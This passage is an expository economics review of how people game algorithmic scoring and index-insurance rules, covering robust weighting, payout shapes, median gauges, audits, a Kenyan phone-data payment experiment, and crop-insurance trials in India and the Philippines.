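Hiding the separate features can make the lender's decisions more accurate. A lender who saw them would give each its full statistical weight, and borrowers would distort them accordingly. The scoring company can commit to giving an easily gamed feature less than that weight, and the lender can't undo this without seeing the features. But the company can't shrink every weight, because the lender would notice that the scores understated the differences between borrowers and scale them back up. The company therefore has to overweight some features to underweight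 others.

Suppose two features measure quality equally well, but people's ability to distort the second varies twice as much, as measured by its standard deviation. Setting every other variance to 1, Ball's equations give these results:

| Rule | Weight on first | Weight on second | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before anyone gamed | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
| Stable, with no commitment | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
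| Best published score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
| Best rule if the payer commits to the payment itself | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from taking gaming into account at all, and commitment adds very little. Commitment matters more when gaming is easier, as in the single-input example. It also saves people effort, because both weights in the last row are lower than in the published score, which reduces the reward for distortion.

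### The shape of the payout

A payer can also choose whether to pay the full amount at a threshold or increase the payment gradually as the model's output rises. With a threshold, gaming is worthwhile only for people who can reach it for less than the payment is worth, so gaming is concentrated among those just short of it. A gradual scale gives everyone a small incentive to game.

For example, suppose that a programme scores people from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score, and that raising a score by *s* points costs the person *s*²/2 dollars. The programme could pay $200 to everyone who scores 50 or above, or pay everyone $2 a point. Either rule would cost it an average of $100 a person if nobody gamed. Under the threshold, everyone between 30 and 50 games, because raising a score by less than 20 points costs less than $200. They are a fifth of the population, so the programme overpays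 by an average of $40 a person. Under the gradual scale, everyone raises their score by 2 points and is paid $4 more. Because this increase is the same for everyone, the programme can cancel it by cutting each payment by $4.

The comparison changes if cheating has a fixed price, as tampering with an instrument often does. If $50 buys a false increase of 20 points, the gradual scale pays only $40 for it and nobody cheats, but with a threshold, everyone within 20 points of it still gains by cheating. If $50 buys 40 points, the gradual scale pays $80 and everyone cheats, whereas with a threshold two fifths of people do. Ignoring the ends of the scale, the programme then loses $80 a head under either rule. A gradual payout therefore protects well against small adjustments but not against one large falsification.

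Randomness can also make a threshold less abrupt. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, analysed rules that give each applicant a probability of acceptance instead of a yes or no. If that probability rises gradually with the score, a small change in score improves the chance of acceptance only slightly. Frankel and Kartik cite the paper as an argument that random allocation can improve accuracy and reduce the burden of gaming. Ball found no such benefit for linear scores. People who care only about the average payment respond to the average rule, so added noise increases the error without discouraging anyone. Randomness is therefore useful mainly for all-or-nothing decisions, and is unnecessary when a payment can vary by the dollar.

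### Combining several instruments

An insurer with several gauges has to combine their readings. A mean lets every gauge affect the result, however implausible its reading, while a median, the middle reading, limits the influence of any one gauge. Suppose five gauges would each read 100, the trigger is 90, and the payment is the shortfall below the trigger divided by the trigger.

| What happens | Mean | Payment | Median | Payment |
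|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| Someone blocks one gauge to zero | 80 | 11% | 100 | 0% |
| Someone blocks two | 60 | 33% | 100 | 0% |
| Someone blocks three | 40 | 56% | 0 | 100% |
| Real drought leaves two gauges at 20 | 68 | 24% | 100 | 0% |

In the last row, farmers near the two dry gauges have lost their rain but receive nothing, so using the median to protect against tampering adds to basis risk. The median also gives no protection once someone tampers with a majority of the gauges.

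The median has a firmer guarantee when each person reports a number and wants the result to be as close as possible to their own true number. It is then strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by misreporting. A person whose number is below the median can move the result only by reporting something above it, which pushes the result further away from their number. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (2020) recounts a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin that, in this setting, a rule that treats everyone alike is strategyproof only if it is a generalised median, meaning the median of the reports together with some fixed constants.

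The same idea extends to fitting a line. The median minimises the sum of absolute errors, and *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) describes how fitting a line by the same criterion, with a suitable rule for ties, prevents people from gaining by misreporting, even as a group. Ordinary least squares lacks this protection because squaring the errors gives extreme reports more influence.

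But insured farmers don't fit the assumption, because they want the index as low as possible, whatever their own gauge should read. If the true readings are 70, 80, 100, 100 and 100, blocking one of the wetter gauges lowers the median from 100 to 80 and triggers an 11 percent payment. Blocking one gauge can lower the median only to the next reading down, so the median protects best when the true readings are close together.

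An insurer can choose a different balance by changing the constants in a generalised median. With five gauges, setting two constants very low and four very high makes the result equal to the fourth-lowest reading. To trigger a payment, someone would then have to block at least two gauges in the example just given, and four where all five would otherwise read 100. A real drought would also have to reach four gauges before the policy paid.

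### Audits and penalties

So far the payer has only changed how it uses the data. It can also check them. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *c* its cost, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty on top of repayment. A cheat who escapes keeps *G*, and one whom the payer catches returns *G* and pays *F*. For someone who cares only about the expected amount, cheating pays if

**(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* > *c***

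An audit therefore deters cheating when *p* is at least (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *F*). The rancher with $300,000 insured can lower the rainfall index from 80 to 60 by blocking a gauge, which brings a gain of about $66,667 at an assumed cost of $5,000. The table gives the detection chance needed to deter this rancher, and to deter ten such ranchers who share the proceeds while one of them blocks the gauge and bears the penalty.

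| Penalty on top of repayment | One rancher, $300,000 insured | Ten ranchers together, $3 million insured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 99% |
| $100,000 | 37% | 86% |
| $500,000 | 11% | 57% |

Repayment alone is a weak deterrent because a cheat who is caught loses little by having tried. A heavier penalty can make up for less frequent detection. But a fixed penalty deters less as the amount insured on one gauge grows, because the gain from blocking the gauge rises while the cost of blocking it stays the same. If the penalty is instead twice the gain, on top of repayment, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough to deter cheating at any insured amount.

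If the other nine ranchers know nothing about the tampering, the culprit weighs only $66,667 against the risk, but the insurer still pays all ten because they share one index. The insurer should therefore base its budget for checking a gauge on the total payout that depends on it.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) combines this reasoning with strategic classification. In its model, a firm chooses a scoring rule and the chance of detecting a fake in each input. People game an input when faking it is cheaper than their best honest alternative, after allowing for the risk of detection. A farmer has no honest way to make a season drier, so for gauge tampering this condition reduces to the inequality above.

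Audits can steer people towards an honest route where one exists. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, fake an income figure for 0.3 or fake an asset report for 0.2. Getting caught costs 2, including the lost acceptance. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, the expected cost is 0.4 for faking the income figure and 0.3 for faking the asset report, so the applicant fakes the asset report. At 40 percent, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A firm that can audit therefore need not discard an informative input just because it is easy to fake.

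Behaviour in this model depends only on *p* multiplied by the total stakes, *G* + *F*, so rare audits with severe penalties can deter gaming as well as frequent audits with mild ones. In practice, the law and the wealth of the person penalised limit what a payer can collect. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. Because audits sometimes accuse innocent people, total welfare is highest when checking is just intense enough to deter gaming.

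Some gaming may remain even under the best policy. If people differ in how much they stand to lose, a uniform audit rate deters those with the most to lose first, and deterring the rest may cost more than it saves. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that remaining gaming doesn't prove that an audit has failed.

The simplest results assume that detection depends on which inputs a person fakes, not on the size of the fake. But if neighbouring gauges read 100, a gauge that reads zero is surely more conspicuous than one that reads 85. When detection also depends on size, a cheat can do best by faking several inputs by small amounts.

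Allocating inspections can be difficult too. When people can cheat in several ways, closing one route achieves nothing if another stays open. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that dividing a fixed inspection budget among many overlapping routes is NP-hard. A fast method exists if the payer aims only to deter cheating and can buy as much inspection as it wants at a constant price. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) showed that the optimal audit policy is simple if everyone past a threshold gets paid, but harder to find if a programme has a fixed number of grants, because each applicant's chances then depend on what the others report.

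### Should the rule be secret?

The argument for keeping payment rules secret is that people who don't know which phone habits raise an aid payment have no reason to change them. Hardt and colleagues hoped that public, strategy-robust rules would perform as well as secret ones, but accepted that some tasks might require secrecy.

They nevertheless judged secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks, outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, and regulations sometimes require disclosure.

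Secrecy can even make a rule less accurate. Ball observes that secrecy helps if it lowers everyone's expected reward from distortion equally, but may do harm if people form different beliefs about the rule. In the earlier programme, with a slope of 1, payments were correct as long as everyone could game with equal ease. Suppose the rule is secret, and half the people guess a slope of 0 while the other half guess 2. The first group shifts its inputs by 0 units and the second by 2. The programme can subtract only the average shift, so every payment is off by one unit. This error is as large as if the programme had ignored the input and paid everyone the same.

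Such differences in belief may arise between social groups. In the model of *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021), each group responds to its own estimate of the rule. One group might learn about the first and third of three inputs, and another about the second and third. If the true weights were 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, people in the first group would not change the second input even though it counts as much as the first. Two equally needy people could then receive different payments because their acquaintances knew different things.

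How much a payer loses by disclosing its rule has to be measured, and the experiment in Kenya measured it in one setting. Index insurers have less room for secrecy because farmers need the formula to judge whether a policy is worth buying. But an insurer can publish the formula, the penalty and the overall chance of inspection while keeping secret which gauges it will inspect and when.

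## A field experiment in Kenya that paid people by an algorithm's guess

To train a strategy-robust rule, a payer must know how far people will shift each input when money depends on it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured these shifts among 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, trained payment rules on the results, and then paid people by those rules. They knew of no earlier work that had estimated such rules, deployed them and evaluated them while people were actually trying to game them. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2026.

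The experiment was modelled on digital credit, in which a lender scores applicants by how they use their phones. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations kept the researchers from lending money, so they paid people according to a predicted characteristic, such as income. Aid programmes that use phone records to find poor households work in much the same way.

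### The app and the three phases

Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, including the timing of calls and texts, the apps opened and the battery level. Each Wednesday the app offered them a new "challenge", and a week later the researchers paid their earnings by mobile money. Amounts below are in US cents and dollars, at about one cent per Kenyan shilling.

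In the first phase, which lasted at least one week for everyone, participants received a flat payment regardless of how they used their phones. This gave the researchers a baseline of how people behave without incentives to change their phone use.

The second phase paid for a single behaviour. One challenge offered 3 cents for each text sent after 6 p.m., up to $10. The researchers randomly assigned both the behaviour and the price. Some prices were negative, so each call or text reduced a starting sum. The two phases overlapped. In each of the first nineteen weeks, about a third of participants had no incentive and the rest had a price on one behaviour.

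The third phase ran for eight weeks from November 2019 and paid participants according to the algorithm's guess. A typical challenge offered up to $10 if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. Others rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was married, had advanced technical skills, or scored above the median on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns. Payments rose or fell in proportion to a few phone habits, between 50 cents and $10.

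This phase separately randomized which kind of rule participants faced and whether they could see it. Some faced a naive rule, which the researchers had fitted to ungamed data with LASSO, a form of linear regression that discards weak inputs. Others faced a strategy-robust rule. The app either hid the rule or disclosed it, giving the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders for trying out different amounts of phone use. Both kinds of rule used at most three inputs, partly so that people could read them on a small screen. Participants who had seen the rule for a characteristic never later received a challenge with a hidden rule for the same characteristic.

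### From prices to manipulation costs

The estimation starts with each person's natural behaviour, meaning what they do when nothing is at stake. The researchers estimated this from the weeks without incentives, using a regression that removed changes common to everyone in a given week.

The researchers then compared people's natural behaviour with their behaviour when paid a price per unit. Like most of the theory, their model assumes a quadratic manipulation cost of *cs*²/2 for a shift of *s* units, so a person who earns *b* cents per unit does best by shifting the behaviour by *b*/*c* units. Because the price was random, the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour between people offered high and low prices to the price itself. They chose the value of *c* that left no relationship between the price and the part of behaviour that the model did not explain. Where the data showed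 little response to the price, a penalty pushed the estimate of *c* towards treating the behaviour as impossible to game.

The published costs make it possible to work out how much a typical participant would change each behaviour in a week for one cent per unit:

| Behaviour | Cost *c* | Predicted change for 1 cent per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
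| Texts sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calls with people not in the contact list | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average length of evening calls, in seconds | 19,761 | practically none |

Participants could change how much they texted much more easily than how much they called, as one would expect from what texts and calls cost. A simpler regression without the cost model showed the same pattern. Paying a cent per text led to about 25 extra texts, 49 times the response to paying a cent for each person called during working hours. The estimate for texts is imprecise, with a standard error of 16.

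More surprisingly, people could raise the number of texts they received almost as easily as the number they sent, presumably by asking friends to write. Paying people for missed incoming calls also increased the number of texts they sent, perhaps because they were asking their contacts to call.

The response grew roughly in proportion to the price, as the quadratic formula implies, though it was weaker when the price was negative. Most estimates of how one behaviour's price affected another behaviour were too imprecise to use, so the researchers set them all to zero. This simplification is harder to defend than the quadratic formula, because the model then treats texts sent and evening texts as separate things to game, although an evening text counts as both.

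### How the costs enter training

Some people also find gaming easier than others, which matters because a model loses accuracy when people game it unequally. The researchers multiplied each person's predicted shift by a personal factor for ease of gaming. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found gaming about 9 percent easier, but most of the variation had no such visible explanation. When all the variation is counted, someone at the 90th percentile of ease could shift their behaviour twice as far as someone at the 10th for the same money.

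To train a robust rule, a computer tries out candidate weights on the inputs. For each candidate, it takes every participant's natural behaviour, adds the shift that those weights would cause, and calculates the resulting payment. It repeats this with different random draws for the unexplained differences in how easily people can game the rule, since a payer will not know this about each person. It then chooses the rule whose payments, after the predicted gaming, come closest to what each person should receive. LASSO leaves out the predicted shift and assumes that behaviour stays natural.

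The two income rules show what difference this makes. Each started from about $3 and then added or deducted the following amounts:

| Cents per unit | Naive | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Under the naive rule, the cost model predicts that a typical participant will send 0.395/0.035, or about 11, fewer texts a week. The robust rule deducted less for texts, so the same calculation gives 3. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are harder for participants to change, instead of shrinking every weight equally.

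A week of phone use is noisy, and someone who sent many texts in a paid week may not be good at gaming, so the researchers shrank their estimates of the unexplained differences between people. At first they had no data to guide the amount of shrinkage, so they used their judgement and picked a value that would make the robust rules noticeably different from the naive ones. They later compared this choice with actual behaviour and kept it, apart from trying another value for one week. This setting matters because, without the unexplained differences, their model was no better than the naive one at ranking how well disclosed rules would perform.

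### What happened when the rules paid out

The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what a rule paid a participant and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristic. They used the root mean squared error, which gives large gaps extra weight. For a yes-or-no characteristic, the correct payment was $10 or nothing. The figures below are averages over all the characteristics and come from the journal's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026).

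| | Naive rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated on behaviour without incentives | $3.66 | $3.73 |
| Forecast by the cost model, rule disclosed | $7.81 | $4.03 |
| Actual, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

With the rules disclosed, the robust rule's error was 51 cents, or 11 percent, lower than the naive rule's. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.021). Average payouts were also lower, at $3.54 a week compared with $3.96.

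The two rules performed about equally when they were hidden (*p* = 0.089). Participants couldn't tell which rule they faced, so the researchers could score everyone's behaviour under both. On this evidence, a payer who can keep a rule secret neither gains nor loses much by making it robust.

People used the information when they had it. When rules were disclosed, 75 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 38.5 percent when rules were hidden. Participants who had to guess how high earners use their phones seem to have often guessed wrong. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the income rule paid for, although neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

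The income challenge on its own gave no clear result. The disclosed robust rule had an error of $3.48 and the naive one $3.68. With only 74 and 90 weekly observations, that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495). The evidence for robust rules comes from the average over many characteristics.

The model predicted the robust rules' error when disclosed to within about 10 cents but overestimated the damage to the naive ones, forecasting $7.81 when the actual figure was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to gaming, without predicting exactly how much gaming there will be. If so, rough estimates of manipulation costs may be good enough for choosing a rule, but they would be a poor basis for budgeting what gaming will cost.

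### The price of disclosure

The same figures give an estimate of what a payer loses by publishing its rule. Disclosing the naive rule raised its error from $3.78 to $4.64, or 23 percent. Switching from the hidden naive rule to a disclosed robust one would raise the error from $3.78 to $4.13, or 9.3 percent. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that robust rules cut the loss from disclosure by 59 percent. The standard errors are large, at 5.9 percentage points for the first increase and 4.2 for the second. The 9.3 percent also uses the hidden naive rule as its baseline. Disclosing the robust rule raised its own error from $3.71 to $4.13, or 11 percent.

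A robustness check casts more doubt on these percentages. Some people in the third phase had earlier helped to reveal the manipulation costs, so the rules might have looked better on them than they would on new people. Björkegren and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without anyone whom the app had previously paid for a behaviour that the rule used. The robust rule still did better under disclosure, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68 for the naive rule. But the 23 percent loss from disclosure disappeared. Both rules did worse when hidden, with errors of $4.41 for the robust rule and $5.12 for the naive one. This reversal may be noise, since the standard error on the $5.12 is 45 cents.

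### Retraining, dropping inputs and asking people

The researchers simulated repeated retraining rather than running it on live participants, using the estimated costs to predict how people would respond to each new version of the rule. For income and intelligence, the retrained rule came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the rule eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining, so a programme would have needed to know when to stop.

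They also simulated a population in which half the people could game the rule ten times as easily as the other half. Plain retraining never became performatively stable. After a thousand rounds it was still alternating between two bad rules, with mean squared errors of about 1,100 and 8,400, against 6.9 for the robust rule. Retraining on the data from all earlier rounds reduced the error to 10.1 by the third version and eventually to 7.2. In that example, a payer who knew nothing about manipulation costs could have got most of the robust rule's benefit by retraining on all its past data, but only after using two very inaccurate versions of the rule.

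A more common precaution is to leave out the inputs that look easy to game. Björkegren and colleagues tested this by restricting LASSO to the half, or the quarter, of behaviours that were hardest to manipulate. The table gives the forecast errors with the rules disclosed. The researchers re-estimated the rules after the experiment, so the naive and robust figures for income differ from those for the rules they deployed.

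| Rule | Income | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, any input | $3.876 | $4.988 |
| Costlier half of inputs only | $3.602 | $4.991 |
| Costliest quarter only | $3.615 | $4.999 |
| Robust, any input | $3.591 | $4.975 |

For income, dropping the half of the inputs that were easiest to game achieved 96 percent of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, it made the forecast slightly worse than doing nothing, because the dropped inputs were useful even after some gaming. Paying everyone $5 would have given an error of almost exactly $5.00, since about half the participants scored above the median. The rule that used only the quarter of inputs hardest to game did no better than this flat payment.

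Ranking inputs by *c* is also flawed because *c* depends on the unit of measurement. The cost of a one-second change in average call length is not comparable with the cost of one more text, and measuring calls in minutes would change the ranking. The robust method avoids this problem because the weight and the cost change together when the unit changes, so the predicted payment stays the same.

Both approaches require estimates of the costs, and the researchers tested a cheaper way to get them than a nineteen-week experiment. They asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to various prices. The answers correlated only weakly with the measured costs (0.30). Respondents thought calls were about 1.4 times as costly to shift as texts, but the measured ratio was nearly 14. Even so, an income rule trained on the survey's costs had a forecast error of $3.644, about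 four fifths of the way from the naive rule's error to the robust rule's. Using the survey's costs did not improve the rule for intelligence.

These comparisons all use the cost model to judge the rules. The robust method trains on that same model, which gives it an advantage it might not have with real people, especially since the model overstated gaming under the naive rules.

### Limits of the experiment

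The phone data predicted income and intelligence only weakly, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation between people (an R² of about 0.03). Even without gaming, such a prediction reduces the error by only about 1.5 percent compared with paying everyone the same. The naive income rule's error was 3.6 percent higher when the rule was disclosed than when it was hidden. That increase is uncertain, but it is more than twice the reduction the phone data could have provided. For these two characteristics, a programme would have lost very little by ignoring the phone data. Some of the other targets were presumably easier to predict because they were measures of phone use, such as the number of texts a person had sent in the first week.

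Average payouts were close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya, about $4.80, but participants could often influence only a tiny part of that. Based on the estimated effort of gaming, a typical person facing the disclosed naive income rule would have raised their weekly payment by about 5 cents, and half of that would only have compensated for the effort. These small gains may be one reason why the income challenge showed no clear difference. By contrast, a single index point is worth thousands of dollars to the holder of a large rainfall policy.

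The choice of target characteristics probably favoured the robust method. The researchers chose characteristics partly because the naive and robust rules for them differed enough, a criterion that was not in their preregistered plan. In the appendix, they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to gaming. The 11 percent improvement is therefore better read as the result of a stress test than as an estimate for a typical programme. Technical mistakes probably disadvantaged the robust method. The deployed rules used preliminary cost estimates, and until the last week a formula for the differences between people contained an error. Under the corrected model, the median robust rule still offered 90 percent of the available improvement.

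Participants also had little time to learn. Each challenge lasted six days, and the whole third phase lasted eight weeks. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying a phone-based lender's decisions, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 from the lender in one day. An experiment this short can't show what happens once someone finds a profitable method and repeats it on that scale.

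The fraudster's lender also made a yes-or-no decision on each loan, whereas the experiment paid a little more for each additional call. The researchers' training method could in principle account for the concentrated gaming that a cut-off causes, but they tested only linear rules.

Finally, participants gamed the rules by actually making calls and sending texts, which the app recorded. The experiment therefore measured the cost of changing behaviour, not of falsifying data. The same design would be hard to extend to falsification, because researchers can offer people random prices for text messages but can hardly offer them to ranchers for blocking a rain gauge or to doctors for inventing a diagnosis.

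## Randomised trials: do insured farmers neglect crops or fake the evidence?

Researchers can study neglect and falsification together by assigning insurance at random and checking whether the insured crops do worse. Trials in India and the Philippines did this with policies that pay for a farmer's own loss. The trial in India detected neither neglect nor faked damage among wheat farmers. In the Philippines, rice farmers lost about a fifth more of their crop to pests and disease on insured plots than on uninsured ones.

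### How photographs settle a claim

Picture-based insurance pays out based on the farmer's own photographs of the crop. Ceballos and Kramer tested it in the Indian states of Haryana and Punjab in the winter of 2016–17 and reported the results in *The Role of Asymmetric Information in Multi-Peril Picture-Based Crop Insurance* (2021). They work at the International Food Policy Research Institute, which introduced the product with the insurer HDFC Ergo, so they were evaluating their own institute's design.

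To enrol, a farmer photographed the plot with a phone app, facing north. The farmer then had to take three pictures a week until harvest, from the same spot and at the same angle. The app recorded the location and laid a faint copy of the first picture over the camera's view, so the farmer could line up distant trees or buildings. At the end of the season, three wheat experts looked through each plot's pictures in sequence, and the insurer paid if they judged the damage to be above 20 percent.

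Each part of this protocol blocks a particular kind of cheating. The location tag makes it hard to submit a picture of somebody else's field. The tag may not distinguish two adjoining plots, but in a picture of the wrong plot, the trees on the horizon would not line up with those in earlier pictures. The fixed view also stops a farmer from photographing the worst corner of the field after a storm. Ceballos and Kramer used wide views because they considered close-ups of damaged plants easier to tamper with. The series of pictures shows whether the crop was healthy before the damage, and whether the damage came suddenly, as it does with hail, or built up over weeks, as it does with neglect.

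A farmer could still ruin only the part of the crop in the picture. Suppose an acre of wheat is worth $400, the policy pays $200 for a total loss, and the picture shows a tenth of the acre. If the experts take the visible part to represent the whole, ruining it costs the farmer $40 and brings in $200. Someone would have to walk the plot or weigh a harvest from another part of it to notice the damage was limited.

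### The trial in Haryana and Punjab

The paper's introduction mentions 100 villages, but its account of the sampling gives 50 villages and 750 invited farmers. *Picture-based crop insurance* (Ceballos, Kramer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report on the same trial, also gives the lower figures. All farmers in the trial received free index insurance against heavy rain and high temperatures, and those in half of the villages also received picture-based cover. In both groups, the insurance applied to one acre and the farmer had to send in photographs.

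The comparison therefore isolates the effect of being paid for visible damage. It can't show whether taking regular pictures deters neglect, because both groups took them.

The researchers surveyed farmers about inputs and labour before and after the season, reaching 690 of them the second time. The experts rated damage for the 467 farmers who had sent at least two pictures, without knowing which cover each farmer had. A field team also weighed sample harvests from 437 farmers, giving them only a day's notice. Together, the two measures can distinguish neglect from faked damage, because neglect would raise the visible damage and lower the weighed yield, whereas faking would raise only the visible damage.

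The table shows the main results. The ranges follow from the published standard errors, and a quintal is 100 kilograms.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of adding picture cover | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage seen in pictures, % of crop | 7.6 | +0.9 | −3.2 to +5.0 |
| Damage blamed on mismanagement, % of crop | 1.0 | +0.1 | −0.8 to +1.1 |
| Weighed yield, quintals per acre | 19.8 | −0.35 | −1.5 to +0.8 |
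| Fertiliser, kg | 112 | +0.8 | −2.0 to +3.6 |
| Pesticide, g | 159 | −7 | −30 to +16 |
| Herbicide, g | 312 | −34 | −84 to +17 |

None of these differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. Ceballos and Kramer also found slightly fewer applications of one fertiliser and slightly more work by female relatives, but they tested so many outcomes that a few differences were likely to appear by chance. They concluded there was no evidence of moral hazard or fraud in this first season.

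### How much the trial could have missed

The result for damage is weak evidence, because the range includes an increase of five points, or two thirds of the average. Damage blamed on mismanagement could have doubled without the trial detecting it. If picture cover had raised damage by 1.66 points, as much as insurance raised pest and disease losses in the Philippines, a trial with this standard error would have had only about a one in eight chance of finding a significant effect.

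The evidence on fertiliser is much stronger, ruling out a drop of more than about 2 percent among all the farmers offered picture cover. That limit rises to about 3 percent after allowing for the more than a third of invited farmers who never sent enough pictures for an assessment. For pesticide and herbicide, the evidence rules out only drops of more than 19 and 27 percent respectively, and farmers would be most likely to skimp on these inputs if insurance covered pests and weeds.

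Farmers may also have had little reason to respond to being insured. The average farm in the trial had about nine acres, and a farmer who sprays nine acres is unlikely to skip one. Judging by how Ceballos and Kramer express farmers' bids, the insured sum was only about 13,000 rupees. Because the cover was free, some farmers may not have known exactly what cover they had. The researchers re-ran the comparison using farmers' own beliefs about their cover and again found no consistent sign of neglect. They warn that moral hazard could still appear as farmers get to know the product.

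Because the cover was free, the trial also couldn't show who would buy it. To test for adverse selection, the researchers held an auction the following July with 100 of the farmers. Each farmer wrote down the most they would pay for a policy, then scratched a card to reveal a price printed in advance. Anyone who had bid at least that much bought the policy at the printed price. Under this rule, farmers do best to bid what the policy is worth to them, since bidding less could make them miss a price they would gladly pay, and bidding more could make them overpay.

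Farmers with more damage or lower yields did not bid more for picture cover. When farmers had to choose which plot to insure, they did not pick worse ones. But the plots differed little in quality, as 98 percent had good soil fertility and 96 percent had good drainage. The researchers had also invited the farmers who took the most pictures, and those farmers may not be typical.

Farmers bid an average of 8.1 percent of the insured sum for the combined policy, while HDFC Ergo's price was 29 percent in the first season and 14.5 percent in the next. Fewer than a tenth of the farmers would have paid even the lower price. Adverse selection on the open market would depend on those few buyers, and there were only ten of them, too few to show whether they were bad risks.

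### The Philippine trial

Gunnsteinsson (2016), in *Information Asymmetries in Crop Insurance*, studied a government insurer's policy for rice. The policy covered typhoons, floods, pests and crop diseases, and paid according to the share of the harvest lost on the insured plot. An adjuster visited after a farmer reported a loss of at least 10 percent, but nobody monitored how the farmer tended the crop before then.

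The trial ran for three main seasons between 2010 and 2012 with farmers who worked at least two plots. Each farmer first ranked the plots they most wanted to insure, knowing that their top choice would have a better chance of winning free cover in a lottery. A computer then assigned 66.5 percent of farmers to have a random half of their plots insured and 30 percent to have none insured. The remaining 3.5 percent got cover on their first choice and a random half of their other plots, which gave every farmer a reason to rank honestly.

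This design separates moral hazard from adverse selection. Plots were insured at random, so comparing a farmer's insured and uninsured plots reveals moral hazard. Comparing the plots the farmer most wanted to insure with the farmer's other plots reveals adverse selection. Both comparisons are between plots of the same farmer, so differences in skill, wealth and attitude to risk don't distort them. The Indian trial had to compare farmers in different villages, which is less precise.

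Farmers lost 1.66 percentage points more of the harvest to pests and diseases on insured plots, an increase of 21.5 percent. Losses to typhoons and floods did not differ. One would expect this pattern if insurance made farmers put less effort into prevention, because they can spray against insects but can do little about a typhoon. Farmers also spent 3 to 5 percent less on fertiliser on insured plots. Gunnsteinsson estimated that moral hazard accounted for 18 percent of payouts for pests and diseases, and 7 percent of all payouts.

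Total losses were 4.6 points, or about 20 percent, higher on farmers' first-choice plots than on their other plots. Farmers favoured land they knew to be prone to flooding, a risk that the insurer's regional price didn't reflect. They also favoured large plots because the free policy covered the whole plot, so the trial probably understates how well they could pick out risky land.

Farmers estimated their own losses when surveyed after the harvest, so they could have exaggerated losses on insured plots to support a claim. Gunnsteinsson finds some reassurance in the fact that storm damage did not differ between insured and uninsured plots. This isn't conclusive, because neighbours can confirm a flood more easily than an insect attack, so a dishonest farmer would exaggerate pest damage instead. The lower spending on fertiliser is harder to explain by exaggeration.

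The journal version, *Experimental identification of asymmetric information* (Gunnsteinsson, 2020), reports larger effects. Preventable damage doubled on insured plots among farmers with high trust in the insurer, and payouts were 72 percent higher on preferred plots. Both figures need some caution. In the 2016 draft, a payout gap of about the same size depended on just 92 farmers who had both their first choice and another plot insured. The registry entry, *Information Asymmetries in Crop Insurance* (Gunnsteinsson, 2018), was made six years after the trial ended, so it cannot show that any subgroup was chosen before the results were known.

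### Why the two trials may differ

The trials may not disagree about crop damage, because the Philippine estimate is well within the Indian range. They do seem to disagree about fertiliser, where the Indian data make a drop of 3 to 5 percent unlikely.

Free cover and inexperience can't explain the difference on their own. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Hidden Information and Market Failures for Crop Insurance in the Philippines* notes that most Philippine farmers also had little or no experience of crop insurance, and their cover was free too. However, some took part in several seasons, which gave them more time to learn. Insurance also covered a much larger share of the farm than in India, because a typical plot was about 1.5 acres on a farm of two or three plots.

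Monitoring is a more plausible explanation. The Philippine adjuster saw a plot only after a reported loss, whereas the Indian experts could look back over the season and estimate damage from mismanagement separately. The photographs may also have changed which plots farmers wanted to insure. In the Philippines, farmers preferred to insure plots far from home, where insurance would save them the most trouble. The Indian farmers tended to choose plots closer to home, perhaps because they would have to keep visiting them to take photographs.

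The land and hazards also differed. Philippine farmers could choose between flood-prone and safer plots, while the Indian plots were nearly uniform. In the Philippines, the gap in losses between farmers' first-choice plots and their other plots was 7.4 points on spread-out farms and 1.8 points on compact ones.

Trust may matter too. A farmer who doubts that the insurer will pay has no reason to let the crop fail, and Ceballos and colleagues found that the Indian farmers had little trust in insurance. If trust does matter, a product that farmers trust could lead to moral hazard that an unfamiliar one does not.

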